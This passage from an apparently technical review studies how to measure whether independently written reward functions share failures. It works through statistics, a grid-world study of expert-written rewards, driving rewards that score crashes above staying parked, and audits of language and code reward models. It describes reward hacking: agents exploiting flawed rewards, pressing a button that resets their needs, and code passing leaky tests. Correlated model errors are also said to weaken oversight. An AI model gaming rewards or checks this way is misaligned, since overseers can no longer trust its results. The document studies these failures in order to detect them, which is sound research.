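Adding the variances for the two strata gives 6.4, so the standard deviation is 2.5. The excess of 8.9 is about 3.5 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The accompanying effect size is an odds ratio, the odds that B fails where A failed divided by the odds that B fails where A succeeded. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate is the sum of ad/n over the strata divided by the sum of bc/n, where a, b, c and d are defined as in the formula for phi and n is the number of tasks in the stratum. The estimate is 4.4 here, compared with 50 when the tasks are pooled.

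Littlewood and colleagues show that the probability of a joint failure always equals the product of the two failure rates, plus a covariance between strata, plus an average covariance within strata. Of the 34 joint failures per 1,000 tasks, 3.5 are expected under independence, 21.6 come from the difference between easy and hard tasks, and 8.9 come from dependence within the strata.

The last part can still partly reflect differences in difficulty. Suppose the hard stratum is a mixture of 50 tasks with a difficulty of 0.2 and 50 with a difficulty of 0.8. Two unconnected specifiers would then fail together on 50 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.64 = 34 of them, so the whole excess would come from sorting the tasks too coarsely. Narrower strata reduce this problem, but each contains fewer tasks, which makes the comparison noisier. An analyst should check whether the excess shrinks as the strata get narrower.

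A permutation test uses the same strata and needs no variance formula. The analyst keeps A's results fixed, randomly reassigns B's failures among the tasks in each stratum, and counts the coincident failures. The p-value is the share of 10,000 such shuffles with at least as many coincident failures as the real data. In the example, the shuffled counts would average 25, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach 34. With more than two rewards, the analyst shuffles each reward's results separately and can test any statistic, such as the number of tasks on which at least three rewards fail. If several tasks are near-copies of each other, their results should be shuffled as a group, since otherwise one shared failure will look like several.

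### Chance-adjusted similarity

Researchers who compare language models often use measures that correct for accuracy but not for difficulty. One of these is error consistency. Let c_obs be the proportion of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let c_exp be the proportion expected from their accuracies if they are independent. Then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong 82% of the time. When two models are equally accurate, κ equals phi, so two unconnected specifiers in the Eckhardt–Lee example would have a κ of 0.39. A positive κ may therefore mean only that two specifiers find the same tasks hard.

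Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to distinguish between different wrong answers and use the probabilities models assign to each answer. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as κ. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. To calculate chance agreement, they assume that each model gives the right answer the same probability on every question, equal to its average, and splits the rest evenly among the wrong answers. Two models that each give the right answer an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions would agree by chance with probability 0.6² + 0.4²/3 ≈ 0.41.

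Applying this to rewards would require a rule for deciding which exploits count as the same, because a reward has no fixed list of wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. To check whether difficulty explained this trend, they grouped questions by the proportion of models that answered correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This is reasonable evidence about the trend, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity between two given models would remain after adjusting for each question's difficulty.

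*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler baseline, random guessing. When two models were both wrong on a four-option question in HELM, a collection of benchmark results, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unconnected models would agree more than 33% of the time.

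### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Strata treat all tasks in a group as equally hard. An item-response model, a tool from educational testing, estimates a separate difficulty for each task and an ability for each specifier:

P(reward j succeeds on task i) = Φ(aᵢ sⱼ + dᵢ)

sⱼ is the specifier's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier tasks, and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong specifiers from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. After fitting the model, the analyst subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and correlates these differences for each pair of rewards. A positive correlation means the two rewards succeed and fail together more than their abilities and the tasks' difficulties predict.

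Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this to 72 language models on HELM and 451 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When they treated all questions as equally difficult, they found strong positive correlations, as with both earlier measures. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations became much smaller, and some became slightly negative.

This could mean that the models share few mistakes once difficulty is taken into account. It could also mean that the item-response model counted shared mistakes as difficulty, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models.

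### Where the difficulty estimate comes from

Using the tested rewards to estimate task difficulty can hide their dependence, most clearly when there are only two rewards. In the example with 34 coincident failures, A alone fails on 25 other tasks and B alone fails on another 25. Suppose difficulty is measured by the number of rewards that failed on each task. Independence then predicts 34 × 34 / 34 = 34 coincident failures on the 34 tasks where both failed, and 25 × 25 / 50 = 12.5 on the 50 tasks where exactly one failed. The observed number on those 50 tasks is zero by definition. The total is 34 observed against 46.5 expected, so two strongly dependent rewards appear to fail together less often than independent rewards would.

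A larger group has the same problem if its members are alike. Jo and colleagues fitted their item-response model to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation between them. As they added models from other developers, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. They got a similar result with 40 random forests that predicted people's incomes. When a homogeneous group shares a mistake, the fitting procedure rates the question as very hard, and only adding models that get the question right can correct that rating.

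Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any dependence. For two rewards, A and B, four types of task are enough: those on which both fail, only A fails, only B fails, and neither fails. Within each type the results are fixed, so no dependence remains.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares models' answers in English and other languages, reports a milder case. It matches questions on a difficulty count that includes the two answers being compared. The paper acknowledges that this removes part of the effect, so the adjusted figure is a lower bound.

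One remedy is to use models outside the tested pair to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match by chance. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* for 703 pairs drawn from 38 models, using the other 36 models for each pair. This accounts for tempting wrong answers, but their formula still uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't remove the overlap in errors caused by some questions being harder than others.

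The same approach can be used for difficulty. With 30 specifiers, a task's difficulty for a given pair is estimated as the proportion of the other 28 whose rewards fail on it. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.09 for a task whose true difficulty is 0.5. Some tasks will therefore end up in the wrong difficulty stratum, which leaves part of the effect of difficulty in the adjusted figure.

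Leaving the pair out of the difficulty estimate is not enough if the remaining specifiers have the same background. To test whether rewards written by one family of AI models share mistakes, a researcher should estimate difficulty from rewards written by people or by other families. If the family's rewards fail together on tasks where the outside rewards rarely fail, those failures count as excess overlap. A difficulty measure that doesn't use failures, such as the number of ramps in a road layout, avoids the circularity altogether, but it may be a poor guide to which tasks are hard.

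### Whether to remove difficulty at all

Someone who trains a system on a combined reward is affected by every joint failure, whatever its cause. The relevant figure for them in the example is therefore the 34 of 1,000 tasks on which both rewards fail. The adjusted ratio of 1.36 could misleadingly suggest that the rewards are nearly independent, even though when one fails on a task, the other has a 58% chance of failing too. Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams were conditionally independent, yet averaging their answers barely helped.

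Someone who wants to reduce the overlap needs the conditional figure, because the remedy depends on the cause. If two rewards overlap because their authors trained together, replacing one author may help. If they overlap only because some tasks are hard for everyone, another author from the same population will on average do no better, so it makes more sense to clarify the task description or find authors with different strengths. The conditional figure is also better for comparing studies, since easy tasks inflate the raw overlap ratio.

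The two figures measure different things, so a study should report both and say where its difficulty estimates came from. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline should be allowed to account for, then checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines. In their own data, the conclusion changed with the baseline. They found that the Hugging Face models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, which they took as evidence of some real shared behaviour. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or too alike for the method to detect their shared mistakes.

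Adjusting for difficulty is least informative when everyone makes the same mistake. If every traffic engineer forgets the on-ramps, every reward fails on every layout where ramps matter, and those layouts have a difficulty of 1. The expected number of coincident failures there equals the observed number, so the conditional analysis shows no excess overlap despite the shared mistake.

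## Thirty experts write a reward for the same task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for the same small task. They wanted to learn how experts design rewards, and did not measure whether the rewards fail together. But their study has most of what is needed to measure that, including a task small enough for a computer to work out exactly which behaviour each reward favours.

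### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task is Hungry Thirsty, a grid world from Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent (the learning system) can move one square, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step, but only if the agent is at the food and isn't thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 per step.

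The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The best plan is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and go back to the water.

A reward for this task is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], which the agent receives in these states:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The true metric, the number of steps without hunger, corresponds to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Any of the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

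Most participants were graduate students at four American research universities. Each had about an hour to try rewards, learning algorithms and settings, and then submitted their best combination. The ten whose agents performed best on the true metric earned a bonus.

### Checking a reward exactly

A 4×4 grid has 16 squares, and the agent can be in any of four combinations of hunger and thirst, which makes 64 states. That is few enough for value iteration to find the optimal policy. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of each state, using the reward there and the values of the states that can follow, until the values almost stop changing.

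Booth and colleagues ran value iteration twice for each layout, once with the true metric and once with the participant's reward. They ran both policies through 100 test episodes and compared the number of steps without hunger. If the two scores matched, the reward was valid for that layout. This check uses the true metric as the oracle and doesn't depend on whether an agent happened to train well.

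The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. They struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with food and water at opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 (5 steps apart) | 4 (16 steps apart) |
| 4×4 | 18 | 15 (3 steps apart) | 10 (9 steps apart) |
| Both | 30 | 25 | 14 |

Sixteen of the 30 experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy fails the task in at least one layout. (An appendix counts six invalid rewards in the easy layout, but the main text implies five.) Some participants may never have seen the hard layout, in which food and water are at opposite corners. The program placed them at random for each training run, and a third of the possible placements are at opposite corners, so someone who trained only three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing that layout.

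### Ranking states by how good they are

In the sessions, 83% of participants chose numbers by ranking the four states. They gave the highest number to being fed and not thirsty, the lowest to being hungry and thirsty, and numbers in between to the other two states. But an agent maximizes total reward over time, and it can stay in a fairly good state indefinitely, so a ranking alone is not enough. Only 30% of participants mentioned how reward accumulates.

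Participant P23 chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] and P25 chose [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Both rewards can make it optimal for the agent to stay at the water and keep drinking, which leaves it hungry for the whole episode.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns b on every step. An agent that follows the intended plan spends much of its time walking, and has to turn back if thirst returns on the way. With food nine steps away, it completes the walk without getting thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Assume that thirst can strike just before each action and that the agent heads for water as soon as it does. The average round trip then looks like this:

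| Distance | Steps per trip | Hungry, not thirsty | Hungry and thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 13.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 9 steps | 17.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

At three steps, this predicts that the best policy is fed for about 96 of 200 steps. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) got the same figure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* when they computed the optimal policy for a layout with food and water at neighbouring corners.

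Multiplying the nine-step row by each participant's numbers, and ignoring discounting, gives the approximate totals for a 200-step episode:

| | Stay at the water | Alternate between water and food |
|---|---|---|
| P23's reward | 100 | 75 |
| P25's reward | 60 | −20 |
| True metric | 0 | 41 |

The same calculation gives a general rule. If an average trip includes y hungry and thirsty steps and z fed steps, staying at the water earns more whenever

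y (b − a) > z (d − b)

Here b − a is what the agent gains by not being thirsty, and d − b is what it gains by eating as well. At nine steps, staying is better if the first gain is more than about half the second. At three steps, the first gain has to be more than about 1.8 times the second. P23's ratio of the first gain to the second is 1.1, so the reward works at three steps and fails at nine, as Booth and colleagues found. P25's ratio is about 1.9, so the reward clearly fails at nine steps and is close to the borderline at three.

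During the session, P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. P23's submitted reward still gave 0.5 for that state. By the rule above, lowering that number to zero would have corrected the reward at nine steps, because it changes the differences between the four numbers. Subtracting the same amount from all four would leave the optimal policy unchanged, since every episode lasts 200 steps.

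Singh and colleagues had already seen a version of this mistake when they searched 3,240 rewards by computer. Some rewards kept the agent from getting thirsty very effectively, but made this so rewarding that the agent ate too little. In the best reward they found, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], the gain from not being thirsty is only 8% of the further gain from eating.

The mistake is also hard to spot by reading a reward. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for this task, many of them from Booth's participants, and asked them to choose the reward in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. When they had only the numbers and the ranked runs, 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance at picking the reward that trained better policies. P23's and P25's rewards share an exploit but have only one number in common, so comparing their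 numbers would not reveal the shared exploit either.

### The learning algorithm as a confound

Most tasks are too large for value iteration, so researchers judge a reward by training an agent on it. If the agent does badly, the reward's optimal policy may be wrong, as with P23 and P25, or the policy may be right but the algorithm failed to find it.

Booth and colleagues showed how much the algorithm matters by training ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The researchers ranked the rewards by the true score the agents accumulated during training, then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

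| What changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A ranking of rewards under one discount factor therefore barely predicts their ranking under another. The discount factor sets how much a reward loses value with delay. Food nine steps away keeps 91% of its value at 0.99 but only 13% at 0.8, so changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy as well as the learning process. It makes sense to treat the discount factor as part of the reward specification, and the validity check did use each participant's own choice. The learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, but changing it still scrambled the ranking.

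These low correlations don't show that the final policies were equally inconsistent, because the score covers all of training. If the agent learns slowly from a reward, that reward ranks low even if the agent ends up with the right policy. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since each score is an average over only ten agents. Ranking the rewards twice under identical settings would show how much of it is noise.

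How well a reward worked also depended on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that participants had tried, all valid in the easy layouts, and used them to train agents with Q-learning and three methods based on neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Tau between PPO and A2C was 0.25, and for the other five pairs of algorithms it was between −0.08 and 0.13. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN agents were fed for an average of about 28 steps per episode over 30 runs, compared with about three for A2C agents.

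Even the scale of a reward can affect training. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. Dividing the second by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first. By the rough rule above, both rewards make alternating optimal at nine steps. But over 5,000 training episodes, DDQN agents accumulated about 138,000 fed steps with the first reward and about 1,000 with the second. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change its optimal policy, but large numbers can destabilize neural network training, which is a likely cause of the difference.

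An algorithm can fail even with a perfect reward. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on [0, 0, 10, 10], the true metric times ten, using three algorithms and a range of settings. The agents were fed for an average of 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 34. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, recalls a similar failure in another grid world, where agents stopped solving the task and learned instead to press a button that reset their simulated needs, even though solving the task was optimal under their reward.

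The choice of training algorithm can distort a measurement of independence in either direction. If a researcher trains every policy with the same weak algorithm, policies trained on sound rewards may fail on the same layouts because the algorithm explores them badly, and the specifiers will appear to share a mistake. If each specifier chooses their own algorithm, unrelated training failures can hide a mistake that they do share. A weak algorithm can also miss an exploit, which makes a bad reward look valid.

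When value iteration isn't possible, the researcher can still take a policy known to perform the task well and compare its score under the reward in question with the trained policy's score. If the known good policy scores higher, the algorithm has not found the optimum, and the bad result doesn't show that the reward is wrong. If the trained policy fails at the task but scores higher, as staying at the water does under P23's reward, the reward favours the failure. Training policies on every reward with several algorithms, as Muslimani and colleagues did, also makes it less likely that one algorithm's weaknesses will determine the result.

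### Measuring overlap with the existing data

Booth and colleagues report how many rewards failed in the easiest and hardest layouts, but not which pairs of rewards failed together across all 12 placements of food and water. Their code and data are public, and Muslimani and colleagues have already reused 31 rewards from them. A further analysis could go as follows:

1. Take each participant's final reward and discount factor.
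2. Run the validity check on all 12 layouts of one grid, which gives a table of 30 rewards by 12 layouts. Repeat for the other grid size.
3. For each of the 435 pairs of rewards, count the layouts on which both fail and calculate the overlap ratio and phi.
4. For each failure, record what the optimal policy does, to see whether rewards that fail together also share an exploit.

This takes 360 runs of value iteration per grid, each with at most 144 states, so an ordinary computer could do it quickly. Phi will be undefined for any pair that includes a reward that never fails. If the results resemble the published ones, about half the rewards will never fail, so phi will be defined for at most about 120 pairs.

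The published counts allow a rough illustration of the overlap that difficulty alone would produce. If we treat the close and opposite layouts as two equally common tasks, their estimated difficulties are 5/30 = 0.17 and 16/30 = 0.53, so the average failure rate is 0.35. If failures were independent, two rewards would fail together 0.35² = 12.3% of the time. The Eckhardt–Lee formula gives (0.17² + 0.53²) / 2 = 15.6%, so the overlap ratio is about 1.27.

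This figure pools participants who used different grids, and nine steps is a much easier distance than 16. Calculated separately, the ratio is about 1.36 for the 6×6 grid and 1.21 for the 4×4 grid.

The counts also suggest that the failures are nested. Sixteen rewards failed in at least one layout, and sixteen failed at opposite corners, so every reward that failed with food and water close together must also have failed with them far apart. This follows from the rough rule, because a longer walk always makes staying at the water more attractive. If the pattern holds for all 12 layouts, then in any pair of rewards, one fails everywhere the other does and is useless as a backup for it. A single pair in the full table in which each reward works on a layout where the other fails would disprove this.

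The 12 layouts give at most six different distances, because swapping the food and the water leaves the distance unchanged. Changing the thirst probability or moving the walls would provide more tasks with little extra work.

The format of the reward is a more serious limitation, because specifiers who choose four numbers can make fewer kinds of mistakes than specifiers who write a program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write reward code, train a policy, and revise the code based on the results. The rewards often outperform human-written ones. But on a set of simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. Value iteration can't check rewards for tasks of that size, so measuring overlap there requires a different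 oracle.

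## Testing published driving rewards without training a policy

Driving is far too large a task for value iteration, but simple arithmetic can expose some faults in a driving reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) chose pairs of drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, calculated the total reward for each drive, and checked whether the totals matched that ranking. Each pair is a probe with human consensus as the oracle, so a weak learning algorithm can't distort the result, but the method only covers comparisons on which people agree.

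Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The main probe compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and subtracts a fixed penalty for a collision. On a 1 km trip, the totals are:

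| | Collision penalty of 20 | Collision penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 30 | −50 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive safely | 100 | 100 |

With the smaller penalty, crashing earns more than staying parked.

Nine of the ten published rewards allowed this comparison. (The tenth was for a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible.) Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total, though one of those was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The returns that Knox and colleagues calculated also show how much larger the penalties would have to be. For five of the seven:

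| Task | Collision penalty | Penalty needed to rank staying parked higher |
|---|---|---|
| City driving along a planned path | 1 | 575 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 10 | 662 |
| Highway driving | 10 | 684 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 3,936 |
| City driving with steering commands | 100 | 17,000 |

These figures depend on assumptions about the trip, such as a length of 1 km for every task except the roundabout. But the gaps are so large that modest changes to the assumptions wouldn't close them.

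The failures also have different causes. Most of these rewards give so many points for speed or distance that the points from half a trip outweigh the collision penalty. In the reward with the motion planner, the main cause is a penalty of thousands of points for staying parked.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still tolerate far too many collisions. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

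G(parked) = p × G(safe arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the invented penalty of 100, this is 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p = 1/3. Driving earns more than staying parked even if nearly two trips in three end in a crash. The corresponding distance between collisions is

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The first term in the brackets is the number of safe trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. Here the formula gives 1 km between collisions. For a reward this simple, this distance always equals the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, so requiring 2,000 km between collisions would take a penalty of 200,000.

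That distance is roughly what Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old American driver. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving in crowds, allowed a collision every 1.02 km. (The article prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, but its formula and final result both imply about −2,342.) The human estimate is rough and counts only collisions reported to the police, but that is unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

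One objection is that a heavy collision penalty may teach the car not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this outcome for a reward that subtracts 1 for a collision and gives nothing otherwise. This reward passes both tests above and has an indifference point of p = 1, so it looks perfectly safe. Comparing a parked car with one that arrives shows the fault, because both score 0. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the true reward but starting training with a smaller one that increases as the car improves.

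A reward can fail a probe and still train a policy that rarely crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated drivers 1 point for reaching their goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, after which the driver can carry on. Hitting one car and then reaching the goal therefore earns 0.25, more than a driver earns by staying parked. But arriving safely earns 1, and in 10,000 new scenarios the trained drivers reached their goals 99.81% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.44%. Ranking a collision followed by arrival above staying parked matters most where a safe arrival is difficult or impossible. A study should count failed probes separately from failed policies.

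Some designers deliberately use rewards that would be faulty elsewhere. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draws each car's collision penalty at random to fill the simulator with different kinds of driver. In a collision at 10 m/s, a mid-range penalty cancels only the reward from four waypoints. That would be a fault in a taxi's reward, but here it helps create the intended variety of drivers.

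### Rewarding good habits

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which rewards behaviour expected to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as the desired outcomes. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The designers of the racing reward reported that their cars stayed in the middle of the track even when another line would have been faster.

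The count of 13 shows that a risky practice was common, but it does not show that all 13 rewards had the same fault. The count also depends on judgement, because publications rarely specify which parts of a reward are shaping. Eight of the 13 publications were examined in detail, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward.

### Why one probe cannot test independence

When seven of nine rewards fail a probe, 21 of the 36 possible pairs fail together. That count would be the same whether the designers had copied each other or each had a 78% chance of making the mistake independently. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the probe has an estimated difficulty of 0.78. Phi is undefined for every pair because it requires each reward's results to vary from case to case.

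Testing independence requires a table with many different probes. One probe could compare braking before an unavoidable collision with hitting the obstacle at full speed. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty grows with the square of speed, so braking scores higher under its reward. Only one other reward, for turning at intersections, ranked the parked car above the crash. It subtracts 10 for a collision at any speed and also penalises time, so not braking scores slightly higher. Other probes could compare a smooth ride with a jerky one, or reaching the destination with driving in circles.

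If two rewards each fail three of ten probes and their failures are independent, they have a 1 in 120 chance of failing the same three. Such a match is weak evidence of dependence when there are 36 pairs to check. With 100 probes and 30 failures each, independent rewards would share nine failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so 16 shared failures would be hard to attribute to chance. An analyst would still have to allow for differences in probe difficulty, and a hundred versions of the parked-car probe with different trip lengths would provide little more evidence than one. Fixing the list of probes before reading the rewards would prevent the analyst from choosing probes that exaggerate the overlap.

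Software can generate such comparisons. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) checks whether successful runs earn more than failed ones, and *PROF* (2025) checks whether expert runs earn more than copies with random noise added. These comparisons take little effort to produce, but many will be too easy to expose a subtle fault.

Muslimani and colleagues combine comparisons of many pairs of trajectories into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total. A reward that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.6. Two rewards with that score might misrank the same 20 pairs or entirely different ones, so measuring independence requires the result for each pair as well as the score.

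### What happens before publication

The nine rewards are not a random sample of what designers might write. All nine come from one research field, and five were written for the same simulator, CARLA. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar omissions in a larger set of driving publications. Twelve publications used a fixed collision penalty that ignored the collision's severity, and nine left out passenger comfort. But the review includes at least five of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues tested, so it is only partly independent confirmation. The shared omissions could come from copying, from the simulator, or from designers separately choosing the most obvious formula.

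Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Booth and colleagues later studied this practice in a controlled setting. The survey found no catastrophic loopholes, probably because the designers had noticed and removed them before publication.

Tuning could also create a shared fault. If a large collision penalty keeps a car from moving early in training, every group has a reason to reduce the penalty, because a paper about a car that never moves is hard to publish. Seven groups could then have ended up with weak penalties even if they all understood how bad a crash is.

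### Measuring the distance between rewards

Another method that needs no training measures how different two rewards are. Comparing their values directly would be misleading, because rescaling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore loses on leaving a state what it gained by entering it.

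Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of difference. It has two steps:

1. Remove any potential-based shaping by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The expectation is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
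2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses under one reward by optimizing the other. The guarantee holds only if the sample covers the transitions that each reward's optimal policy makes.

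They tested this requirement with a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it is higher near a false goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on those from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the false goal more often. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

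Later distances account for how the environment works. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) compares rewards only on transitions that are roughly physically possible. *STARC* (2023) introduces distances that can predict the worst-case loss better than either earlier method, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that some of them can take about as much computation as learning a policy.

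A large distance doesn't mean that two rewards have independent errors. Suppose a traffic controller makes a single choice among five plans, and only blocking the ramps fails the intended task:

| Plan | Reward for speed | Reward for little braking |
|---|---|---|
| Block the ramps | 10 | 10 |
| Plan 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Plan 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Plan 4 | 0 | 8 |

When there is only one decision, EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant. If the five plans have equal weight, the correlation between the rewards is −0.38 and the EPIC distance is 0.83. Blocking the ramps is the best policy under both rewards, even though they are far apart by this measure.

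A small distance between rewards is just as ambiguous, because similar rewards may share a mistake, as seven of the nine driving rewards did on the parked-car probe. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when the true reward is unknown, researchers could group similar rewards and treat larger groups as more likely to be correct, but the largest group may be the one that shares a mistake.

### Recent audits of language and code rewards

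In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) audited ten published reward models for language without training a policy on any of them. They had each model score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as the "greatest ever", and compared the rankings with one from a website where visitors choose between pairs of items. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" about 200th and the models ranked it 6,591st, possibly because references to identity groups often appear in the responses that raters reject as harmful.

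The higher agreement between models is consistent with shared errors, but the website's visitors may not be representative, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Some of the models' shared difference from the visitors could therefore come from the human baseline. The selection of models is also a problem, because nine of the ten came from the top 20 of a public leaderboard.

Rewards based on software tests have a more reliable oracle. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) samples programs from a language model before training and flags those that pass a benchmark's original tests (about three per task) but fail a newer set of roughly 100. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or feeding a checker many generated inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Running the same wrong programs through test suites written by different teams would show which ones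 more than one suite accepts. This would require no training, but it would miss exploits that a model discovers only while optimizing the reward.

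## Training on one reward model and scoring under the others

A cross-scoring matrix has one row for the policy trained on each reward and one column for the scores under each reward. Because each policy is optimized against its own reward, the matrix can reveal exploits that appear only under optimization. Most of the compute goes to training, which grows in proportion to the number of rewards. With ten rewards, ten training runs produce all the policies needed to fill the matrix's 100 entries.

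### Normalized transfer

Let π_0 be the starting policy, π_i the policy trained on reward i, and J_j(π_i) the average score of that policy under reward j. Raw scores under different rewards can't be compared, because one reward may run from 0 to 1 and another from −5,000 to 0. Normalized transfer removes the units:

T_ij = [J_j(π_i) − J_j(π_0)] / [J_j(π_j) − J_j(π_0)]

Transfer from reward i to reward j is the improvement under j from training on i, divided by the improvement under j from training on j itself. A transfer of 0.6 means that training on i delivered 60% of the improvement that training on j did. Rescaling reward j or adding a constant to it doesn't change the ratio, even if the constant differs for each prompt, as long as every policy answers the same prompts. This is convenient for language reward models because training on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt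 doesn't determine those constants.

Transfer is negative if training on i lowered the score under j. It exceeds 1 if training on i found a better policy for j than training on j did, which is a sign that π_j is undertrained.

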